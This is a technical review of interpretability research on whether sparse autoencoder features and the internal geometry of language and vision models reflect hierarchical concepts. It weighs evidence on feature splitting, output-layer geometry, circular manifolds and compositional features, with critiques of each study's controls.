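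One such cluster in GPT-2 Small had eight features, seven of them for the days of the week. The eighth, the hub, was active together with the feature for a particular day when the token had no space in front of it, as in "Monday" at the start of a line. On its own, it looked like a second feature for Tuesday. In similar clusters, the hub marked American rather than British spelling, or "Germans" rather than "German". These hubs modify the specific features and are not more general versions of them, as a feature for "day of the week" would be.

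In one cluster of features in Gemma-2-2B, the relative strength of two features varied with the quantity a phrase described. One feature responded to "some of" and the other to "all of", and both were active on phrases in between. The phrase tended to be "many of" when the "some of" feature was stronger, and "almost all of" when it was weaker.

Clarke and colleagues' measure makes true parents hard to find. They chose Jaccard similarity partly to discount pairs in which one feature is active wherever the other is, which is how a true parent relates to its child. *Animal* and *elephant* would score only 0.25 even with full activation coverage, and a feature for an animal that made up 1% of the animal inputs would score 0.01. So the graphs are weak evidence of how many parents a dictionary contains, but they do show that a feature can be central in a co-activation graph without being general.

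The clusters became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary may have to represent a red circle with one feature for red and one for circles, while a larger dictionary can include a single feature for "red circle".

### Stitching two dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and compared them using a method they developed called *SAE stitching*. The basic step is to add one feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error.

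Suppose the activation vector for an elephant is $a + e$. If the small SAE has only an animal feature, it returns $a$, with a squared error of 1. Adding a feature with direction $e$ removes the error. If the small SAE already has an elephant feature, adding a second gives $a + 2e$, and the error rises from 0 to 1. Leask and colleagues call a feature *novel* if adding it reduces the error and a *reconstruction* feature if it repeats what the smaller SAE already has.

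Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut, a feature counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest. Adding all of these to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to account for so many novel features, because 94% of features had a close match when the two SAEs were the same size.

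One of the novel features responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The average over all 657 features followed a similar pattern. The smaller dictionary was evidently missing information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

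For the remaining features, Leask and colleagues linked every pair across the two SAEs that exceeded the threshold, then swapped the smaller SAE's features in each connected group for the larger SAE's. By adding novel features and swapping the others, they could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. Their effect on the error is less clear, because Leask and colleagues report an average improvement but also say that swapping a group generally makes the error worse. The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, but required a threshold of 0.4.

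The shortcut can misclassify the features that matter for a hierarchy. An elephant feature that has absorbed the animal direction has a similarity of 0.71 to that direction, just above the threshold, so it would count as a reconstruction feature even though the smaller SAE has no feature for $e$. The 43% figure is therefore the share of features in new directions, and some of the remaining features may also carry new information.

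### Features that combine other features

Some features in the larger dictionaries closely matched several features in the smaller one, rather than splitting from a single parent. Leask and colleagues use colored shapes to illustrate what may be happening. A dictionary with six features can represent three colors and three shapes separately, with two features active on each input. A dictionary with nine features can represent each combination with its own feature, so only one is active at a time.

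Combining separate features into joint ones lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, representing a blue square with one joint feature of unit length lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Absorption lowers the penalty in the same way, although here neither concept implies the other. The dictionary's size limits how far this can go, because three properties with ten values each take 30 separate features or 1,000 joint ones.

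*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this idea on data with a known composition. According to Clarke and colleagues, the SAEs extracted the combinations but not the separate parts. The model had only two hidden dimensions, so the test shows that the effect can happen but not how often it does in a language model.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 Small by training a second SAE on a large SAE's 49,152 decoder directions. This *meta-SAE* expresses each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby broke down into meta-features for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

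The results are suggestive, with some large gaps. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features. A wrong option from the same field, such as another physicist when the answer was Einstein, would have been harder to rule out.

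The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-features with the most similar features from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Combinations of features from a small dictionary can therefore approximate many features in the large one.

### Hierarchy or budget?

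There are two explanations for splitting. On the first, the model has both general and specific concepts, and a larger dictionary has room for more of the specific ones. The HSAE of Luo and colleagues, which trains several SAEs and the links between them together, rests on this view. On the second, the dictionary's budget and the sparsity penalty produce the narrow features, whatever the model's concepts are like. The two lead to different expectations:

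| | If the model has a hierarchy | If the budget and penalty are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Independent properties, such as color and shape | Stay separate | Merge into joint features when there is room |
| Which splits appear first | Those that match the model's own distinctions | Those for the most common combinations in the data |
| Links between dictionary sizes | Agree whichever sizes are compared | Change with size and sparsity |
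| Very large dictionaries | Stop splitting when the model's concepts run out | Keep splitting while common combinations remain |

The toy experiments favour the second explanation on the first point, at least as a description of what SAEs do. The merging that Bricken and colleagues saw also fits this explanation. If "blue" and "square" both split into combinations, "blue square" descends from both, so the links between dictionaries cannot form a tree. But a hierarchy where a child can have several parents would produce the same links, since a blue square is both blue and a square. The two explanations differ on whether the model treats "blue square" as a concept, and the links don't show whether it does.

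Meta-SAEs leave the same ambiguity. If the model has a hierarchy, an elephant feature that has absorbed *animal* should decompose into *animal* and something specific to elephants. Likewise, Einstein belongs to the broader categories of scientist and famous person. Decomposition shows, as Leask and colleagues claim, that these features can be divided, but it doesn't show that their parts are unrelated.

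The specific effects on output, such as "dataset" after "the" in machine-learning prose, are the best evidence for the first explanation, but they are not decisive. A feature's effect on this one-layer model's output is roughly linear in its direction, so a joint direction for "the" and "machine learning" would have roughly the combined effects of both, even if the model has no separate concept for the pair.

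O'Neill and colleagues found inconsistent matches between features across dictionary sizes. This counts against a clean hierarchy, though the evidence is weaker because they changed sparsity along with size. None of these studies tested whether common combinations split first, and none found a size at which dictionaries stop growing more detailed. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 series, reconstruction error was still falling, from 1.21 to 1.14, as the dictionary grew from 49,152 to 98,304 features. Endless splitting could also occur because a concept varies continuously and many narrow features each cover a small part of its range.

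The budget and the penalty are enough to produce splitting, so splitting alone is weak evidence that a model's concepts form a hierarchy. It is not evidence against a hierarchy either, because the same penalty would act on hierarchical concepts too. There is also no obviously correct dictionary size. When Leask and colleagues used the single best feature to classify texts in eight datasets, the best size varied between datasets, and they advise choosing it to suit the task. To tell whether splitting reflects a hierarchy in the model or only the budget and the penalty, researchers need evidence of how the model itself represents general and specific concepts that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary.

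## Do language and vision models themselves arrange concepts in a hierarchy?

Researchers can look for a hierarchy in a language model's output layer without relying on any dictionary. The layer stores one vector for every token in the vocabulary, so they can check whether the vectors for birds, mammals and animals are arranged as a hierarchy would predict. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived a prediction about the angles between such vectors and tested it on WordNet, a database that sorts English words under more general ones. The angles matched the prediction, but critics found nearly the same angles among random vectors, so the evidence for a hierarchy depends on the control experiments.

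### Steering without side effects

A language model turns a text into a final vector $\ell$ and has a vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\ell \cdot g(y))$. Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens by

$$v \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

whatever the text was.

Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by the effect of adding it. Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. If it also raised the odds of mammals over birds, it would partly be a mammal vector. The animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word. Its dot product with all other words must be lower, and they set it to zero. They then set the vector's length equal to the animal words' projection onto it, so that concepts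 can be added and subtracted.

A right angle depends on the choice of inner product, and the model's predictions don't fix that choice. One can stretch the token vectors and shrink the text vectors to match, and every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues use a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, a text's language can change without changing the sex of the person it describes. They estimate this inner product by whitening the original token vectors $\gamma(y)$:

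$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

This rescales the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

Their main theorem states that the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The difference between the bird and animal vectors represents the choice between birds and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect that choice, so it is perpendicular to this difference under the causal inner product. For the same reason, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors.

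The vectors for sibling concepts such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. If the model can divide probability among the three in any proportion, this shape is a triangle. The vectors can't lie on one line, because moving along it to favor one concept would also shift the balance between the other two. More generally, $k$ siblings whose probabilities can vary this freely form a simplex, the shape with $k$ corners that spans $k-1$ dimensions.

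### An example in three dimensions

Suppose there are only three animal words, one for each kind, and every other word sits at the origin:

$$\text{bird} = (3,0,0), \quad \text{mammal} = (0,3,0), \quad \text{fish} = (0,0,3)$$

These are also the vectors for the three concepts. The animal vector must have the same dot product with all three, so it points along $(1,1,1)$. The rule for lengths then makes it equal to $(1,1,1)$, the average of the three. The difference between bird and animal is $(2,-1,-1)$, and its dot product with $(1,1,1)$ is $2-1-1=0$. The three concept vectors end at the corners of a triangle perpendicular to the animal vector. Adding the animal vector to a text's vector raises the log-odds of each animal word over any non-animal word by 3 and leaves the odds between bird and mammal unchanged.

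The bird vector itself is the animal vector plus a refinement, so the two are not perpendicular (their cosine similarity is 0.58). The absorbed elephant direction $a+e$ has the same form, so it is not in itself a mistake. Park and colleagues expected SAEs to have trouble separating such similar directions, and suggested representing *animal*, *mammal minus animal* and *bird minus animal* instead. Two later designs, MP-SAE and H-SAE, build on this geometry.

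### Measuring the angles on WordNet

Park and colleagues treated each WordNet entry as a concept that includes all the words below it. They kept entries with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. That vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, each represented in 2,048 dimensions. They also tested the nouns on LLaMA-3-8B and got largely the same results.

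The researchers first checked whether each WordNet category had a consistent direction in Gemma. They estimated the category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for all others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Most WordNet categories therefore have a direction in Gemma that also fits words not used to estimate it.

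Throughout the noun hierarchy, the parent vector was nearly perpendicular to the child-minus-parent difference, with a cosine close to 0. When a random concept replaced the parent, the cosine was far from 0. This control is weaker than it looks, because subtracting an unrelated vector automatically makes its cosine with the difference negative, about −0.71 if the two original vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

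The shuffled vectors, a harder test, also produced right angles. Park and colleagues traced this to the word lists, since every bird word is also on the animal list. Suppose random token vectors are all perpendicular, with squared length $d$, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. A parent with $N$ words then has a dot product of $d/N$ both with any child and with itself, so the child-minus-parent difference is perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean. The three-dimensional example works for the same reason.

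To break this link, they re-estimated each vector from a separate random sample of 70% of the words, so that the child's sample no longer fell entirely within the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors and moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They concluded that the right angles reflect meaning.

The same calculation predicts that shift. On 70% samples of random vectors, the expected cosine is −0.24 for a child with half its parent's words and −0.19 for one with a third. Real vectors avoid the shift if a child's words lie as far along the parent's direction as the parent's words do on average, including words outside the sample. The held-out words had already shown something very similar, so the split test confirms that the categories are coherent but adds little about the angle between levels.

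Similarity between siblings is better evidence of a hierarchy. Sibling concepts such as bird and mammal had similar vectors in Gemma, and the similarity disappeared after shuffling. Neither the word lists nor the number of dimensions would produce this similarity. The theorem doesn't require it either, since the siblings in the three-dimensional example are perpendicular.

Park and colleagues also calculated what happens to the log-odds when one adds the difference between two parent concepts to a text's vector:

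| Vector added | Change between parents | Child pair | Change between children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal → reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid → solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal → food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist → contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete → player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The averages fit the theory, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, the odds for an individual pair of words often shift by a factor of three. This is also a weak test of what the model does, because the changes follow directly from the dot-product formula. They reflect the geometry of the output layer and involve none of the computation before it.

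### Nonsense categories pass too

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that whitening and high dimensions make right angles and polytopes almost inevitable. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories, each of about 100 random objects, and found the same right angles and simplices. Both also appeared when they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

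They also tested emotion words, expecting opposites to point in opposite directions, but found that joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular. This control is less convincing than the other two because joy and sadness are both emotions, and the theorem doesn't require opposites to have a negative cosine.

Their mathematical argument starts with six tokens in six dimensions. Whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular, and then the theorem holds for any grouping. They call the first three letters of the alphabet "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and give each blegg its own made-up subcategory. (Golechha and colleagues add the three letter vectors to get the blegg vector, which actually breaks the first right angle. Their average, which is what the rule for lengths gives, restores it.)

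Gemma has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random vectors in that many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, because the cosine between random vectors in $n$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.022 for Gemma. A few random points in 2,048 dimensions also almost always form a simplex.

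Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared without whitening. They took this as support for the causal inner product, but it would also happen if whitening creates the angles. Their published paper doesn't cite the objection, and its controls address only part of it. Given the objection, the right angles and the polytopes can't be taken as evidence of a hierarchy. The consistent directions for held-out words and the similarity between siblings still show that Gemma's output layer groups words by meaning, with related groups close together.

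### A possible origin in word statistics

This grouping may come just from which words appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". They worked out what this implies for word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from its neighbors in text.

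In a small tree of organisms, they modeled the association between two words that are $d$ steps apart as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. Consider just the four lowest words: flower, tree, bird and fish. A word's association with itself is 1.97, with its sibling (two steps away) 0.17, and with each of the other two (four steps away) 0.014. The main directions of variation are then:

| Pattern across the four words | Strength (eigenvalue) |
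|---|---|
| Same value for all | 1.97 + 0.17 + 0.03 ≈ 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | 1.97 + 0.17 − 0.03 ≈ 2.11 |
| Flower against tree, or bird against fish | 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 |

Nava and Wyart proved that broad divisions rank above finer ones in any complete binary tree where association is positive and falls with distance. They found the same order in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's output vectors.

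Word2vec learns only from nearby words, so this kind of geometry doesn't require a mechanism for reasoning about categories. The geometry could still be useful to a model that has such a mechanism. Nava and Wyart also tested tidy cases, selecting binary trees and giving each word a single parent.

### Clusters among SAE directions

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found a similar link between co-occurrence and geometry in SAE features. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12, and counted how often two features were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They clustered the features by these counts, ignoring their directions. With two clusters, one contained mostly features for code and mathematics and the other mostly features for English text. With three, the English cluster mainly split into one for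 short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

These clusters also occupied different regions of activation space. When Li and colleagues clustered the features again by direction alone, the agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above chance. A classifier that predicted a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its direction performed 74 standard deviations better than it did on random directions.

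Those figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the link is. With thousands of features, even a modest link would be many standard deviations from zero. Neither test distinguishes a hierarchy from a flat set of topics. Two features can be active in the same block without ever being active on the same token, so they may share a topic without being parent and child. SAE training may also add to the effect, since absorption mixes a parent's direction into its children.

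At a smaller scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms formed by related concepts, such as man, woman, king and queen. Their first search, among SAE directions, found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's own activations for related word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, where the parallelograms became much clearer after they removed irrelevant directions such as word length. The removal method uses the known relations to separate the groups, so the method itself guarantees some of that improvement. Regular relations like these also don't make a hierarchy, because a capital is not a kind of country.

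At the largest scale, the SAE directions were spread unevenly. Their variance along successive principal components fell off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. A hierarchy could produce this unevenness, but so could many other patterns of correlated concepts.

### A vision model and the ImageNet tree

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE features with the ImageNet tree, which arranges 1,000 image classes under WordNet concepts. They studied DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels, and trained a separate SAE with 12,288 features on each of its 40 layers. Each SAE took the class token as input, a vector that summarizes the whole image.

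A feature's *ontological coverage* is measured on the smallest branch of the tree that contains every image class activating the feature. It is the share of that branch's classes that activate the feature. This differs from activation coverage, which compares a parent feature with a child. One layer-24 feature responded to seven bird species, and the smallest branch containing them has about 59 classes, so the feature's ontological coverage was 0.119.

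In the early layers, the class token carried almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. Later layers had more features that matched a branch, and at layer 36, 90 features responded to several classes and covered their branch completely, including features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. (The paper's discussion gives early layers the stronger alignment, which contradicts these results.)

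This is evidence that DINOv2 forms some general categories without being taught them, but 90 features are less than 1% of the dictionary. Small branches are also easy to cover. ImageNet has only two whale classes, the orca and the grey whale, so a feature that responds to both has full coverage. Olson and colleagues didn't compare the count with random groupings or with groups of classes that only look alike. Finding a whale feature also doesn't show that the SAE has a separate orca feature that is active alongside it, which a hierarchy of features would require.

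### Changing the parent concept

To find out whether a model uses a parent concept, researchers have to change the concept inside the model and observe what happens. Few studies have done this, and the earlier spelling experiment with the word "short" is only a limited example.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, came closer to a direct test. They studied the inner layers of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using relations that each model already got right, such as Paris being part of France. For each subject area and level, they approximated the model's step from child to parent with a linear map, then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent. They tested the maps on branches they had not trained on. For example, they trained the location maps on Europe, the Americas and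 Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

With the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the France direction from the representation of "Paris", added the Germany direction, and counted a success if Germany became more likely than France. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report:

| Subject area | Correct parent decoded | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
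| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organizations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

Swaps using a standard linear classifier's directions succeeded less often, between 20% and 58% of the time. The model therefore seems to use these directions when it names a parent, though not always. One intervention made the model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, while another failed to make it treat LeBron James as a tennis player.

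A parent concept could often be decoded even when swapping directions failed to change it. On the examples that all four models got right, Qwen3 14B's directions identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of swaps worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned in one subject area often decoded parents in another, but for some pairs of areas the swaps almost never worked. So being able to decode a parent concept with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

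Sakata and colleagues also argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every subject area. On a measure of overall shape, hierarchies from different areas differed from one another by an average of 1.88, and from nouns in ordinary text by 4.87. But the hierarchies were represented by directions from the fitted maps and the ordinary nouns by raw activations, so the difference in processing may explain part of the gap.

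The swaps test only whether the model can name a concept's parent category. If the model reasoned with a hierarchy, changing the parent should also change its answers about properties that depend on the parent. For instance, if an intervention made the model classify an unfamiliar bird as a fish, the model should also answer that it has gills instead of feathers, while still classifying it as an animal.

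The decoded levels were also not always consistent with each other. For "dolphin", the maps correctly gave cetacean as the parent, but fish instead of mammal one level up. For the Chinese city of Leping, they gave the wrong country, India, but the right region, Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues fitted each level separately, so nothing forced the answers to agree.

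## Could the structure be something other than a tree?

Sakata and colleagues knew in advance which concept was the parent of which. A researcher who starts from an SAE has to infer the parents from the way narrow features nest inside broad ones, but structures other than trees also produce nesting. A continuous shape can produce it if an SAE with a small dictionary divides the shape into wide pieces and one with a larger dictionary divides it into narrow pieces. Independent attributes, such as color and shape, can produce it too, since a feature for red triangles fits equally well inside a feature for red things or a feature for triangles.

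### A circle cut into arcs

Suppose a model represents wind direction as a point on a circle, and every direction is equally common. A TopK SAE with four features, one active at a time, gives each feature an arc of 90°. An SAE with eight features gives each 45°. Researchers call a smooth shape like this circle a *feature manifold*. Covering it with features that each respond to one stretch is called *tiling*. If the broad arcs meet at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the narrow ones at every multiple of 45°, each broad feature contains exactly two narrow ones, with an activation coverage of 100%.

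These features nest perfectly, but rotating all their boundaries by 20° gives another tree with equally perfect nesting and the same loss. The two trees group wind directions differently. Winds from 80° and 100° activate different parent features in the first tree, but in the second they activate the same narrow feature, which runs from 65° to 110°.

The arcs of two SAEs trained separately would rarely line up so neatly. But at least four of the eight narrow arcs would lie entirely inside a broad one, and each of the others would have at least half its length inside one. Judging by coverage, the arcs would still look like parents and children.

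The loss encourages this splitting. If each feature's direction points to the middle of its arc, the average squared error is 0.18 with four features and 0.05 with eight, and only one feature is active in either case.

Repeated training can show whether the divisions are real. Real boundaries should recur from run to run, whereas on an even circle each run can settle on a different rotation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) suggests that different random starting weights could cause such differences. The comparison has to use the inputs that activate each feature, because comparing directions can miss the rotation. After a 20° rotation, each direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its nearest counterpart, high enough to count as a match under most rules, but the two narrow arcs share only 25 of their 45 degrees. Recurring boundaries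 don't prove a hierarchy, because uneven data alone could hold them in place, for example if most winds came from the west.

A parent concept should also matter when no child is present. "The animal ran off" mentions an animal without naming a kind, so a model with an animal concept should represent that concept when it reads the sentence, and changing the concept's direction should change the model's predictions. A broad arc of wind directions has no such cases, because every wind within it also falls in one of the narrow arcs.

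### Circles in real models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need several dimensions. They call such a concept *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The definition therefore excludes combinations of independent attributes, such as latitude and longitude, and sets of mutually exclusive siblings, such as dog breeds.

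Researchers clustered SAE features with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 clusters, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their measures of irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had similar circles for days and months.

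To test whether models use the circles, the researchers had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral chose the right day for 31 of 49 prompts and the right month for 125 of 144, while Llama chose correctly for 29 and 143. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector. A circle recovered from SAE features in Mistral's layer 8 worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. With the SAE circle, the new answer outscored the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 with the fitted circle.

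The interventions show that the models read the day from this plane, but not that they calculate by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced similar questions through Llama-3.1-8B and found that it uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of a months question into a plain addition problem, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never output a month. The addition happened in layer 18, while a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from about layer 22.

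The weekday circle may not be continuous, either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation towards the day before or after. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model predicted a train's departure time, moving the weekday's representation halfway to the next day's along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. After the researchers subtracted the shift that each context causes for all seven days alike, the activations from web text formed seven separate clusters.

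Seven separate days would give an SAE natural boundaries, so the same day features could recur across runs. But the days wouldn't have obvious parent features, because Monday is next to both Sunday and Tuesday on the circle and could be grouped with either. Gupta and colleagues came close to testing for such a parent with prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the center as the odds evened out, not into the space between the two days, where a "Monday or Tuesday" concept might lie. Weekdays are discrete, though, so this result is only weak evidence about continuous concepts like color or temperature.

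### How many features a shape can use up

A shape can also distort how a dictionary grows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into smaller tiles, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. A large SAE might therefore use its features to divide a common shape more finely instead of learning rare concepts. Any apparent tree would then be deepest where a shape is common, even if the model's concepts are more detailed elsewhere.

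In their mathematical model, the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a shape falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ features cover it. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of $N$ features discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large yields about five times as many discovered concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a shape, 100 million features yielded 3 million discovered concepts.

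Real SAEs may avoid this problem. When the points also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss leveled off at about two features per dimension, enough to point both ways along each axis. This is probably because a ReLU feature relies on a fixed threshold to stay within its arc. A threshold that confines a feature to 45° at strength 1 lets it spread over about 125° at strength 2 and keeps it inactive at strength 0.9. TopK SAEs rank features against one another, so varying the strength might not stop them from tiling. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes.

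Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in the Gemma Scope SAEs by checking whether features had neighbors with almost the same direction, and found that few did. This check would miss coarse tiling. If eight features tile a circle evenly, neighbors have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, and it takes 26 features to exceed 0.97. They leave open whether shapes use up many features in practice.

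There is more direct evidence of tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that temperatures, colors and years formed curved shapes in the model's activations. They trained five SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, and the features generally responded to limited stretches of a shape, with much overlap and redundancy. Features whose tiles don't overlap are never active together, and neither are siblings such as cat and dog, so co-activation counts can't distinguish a tiled shape from a set of siblings.

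In most of the SAEs, some features for calendar years carried information about the decade, while others carried information about the last digit and were active every ten years. The year 1987 could therefore activate one feature for the 1980s and another for years ending in 7. The two kinds of feature don't form a tree, because a last-digit feature is active in every decade.

### Attributes that combine

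Any decade can be combined with any last digit, and any color with any shape. With three colors and three shapes, a tree that sorts by color first needs a separate "triangle" node under red, green and blue, while one that sorts by shape first repeats each color under every shape. Which attribute comes first is arbitrary. A directed acyclic graph avoids the duplication by giving "red triangle" two parents, "red" and "triangle".

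A product therefore differs from a tree in how many parents a feature has. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", which might share a feature for yellow while other features represent the body part. The parents in a product can also vary independently, so red occurs with every shape, whereas *elephant* can't occur without *animal*.

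Counting parents this way requires an SAE that keeps the attributes separate, and sparsity can prevent that. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four concepts that behaved like two colors and two shapes. Each input contained one color and one shape, and a small network compressed the four concepts into two dimensions. The network placed the colors at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the compressed vectors mostly learned a diagonal direction for each color-shape combination, whether the color and shape in an input had equal strengths or strengths that varied independently. A penalty on similar directions, similar in general idea to OrtSAE's, did not help.

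Simple arithmetic shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the color and the shape. Four features along the axes and four along the diagonals both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the sums of their activations differ:

$$\text{separate: } a + b \qquad\qquad \text{combined: } \sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b)$$

If the strengths are equal, the saving is the same as for the blue square earlier. If they vary independently between 0 and 1, the average sum is 1 for the separate features and 0.94 for the combined ones. The combined sum is about 6% lower even though two combined features are usually active.

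A commenter on the post objected that with equal strengths every data point lies on a diagonal, so the combinations really are that dataset's features, and Anders agreed. The commenter also argued that when the strengths are independent, the data vary most along the diagonals. But points spread evenly over a square have the same variance in every direction, so in that case the preference for the diagonals comes from the penalty.

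A fairer test includes inputs with only one concept. On those inputs, a separate feature has an activation of $a$, while the combined features' activations total $\sqrt{2}\,a$. For an SAE with four features and independent strengths, the separate features have the lower penalty once about 22% of inputs contain a single concept. Anders and colleagues tried 75%, and the SAEs found the separate concepts more often, but still not reliably. Part of the failure is therefore probably that training doesn't reach the best solution.

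A combined feature is sometimes the right one. *PolySAE* (2026) uses the example of "Starbucks", which an ordinary SAE must represent either with its own feature or as "star" plus "coffee". The second option can't distinguish a mention of the company from a text that mentions a star and coffee. PolySAE's decoder therefore adds terms for interactions between features. To tell a true compound from an artefact of sparsity, researchers would have to check whether the combination affects the model's output in a way that its parts together do not.

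### Trees, shapes and products together

These structures don't exclude one another. Within the tree under *animal*, *elephant calf* combines a species with an age, and age itself may lie along a curve. Engels and colleagues proposed that activations are sparse sums of low-dimensional pieces, and Bhalla and colleagues use a similar formula:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} m_i(x)$$

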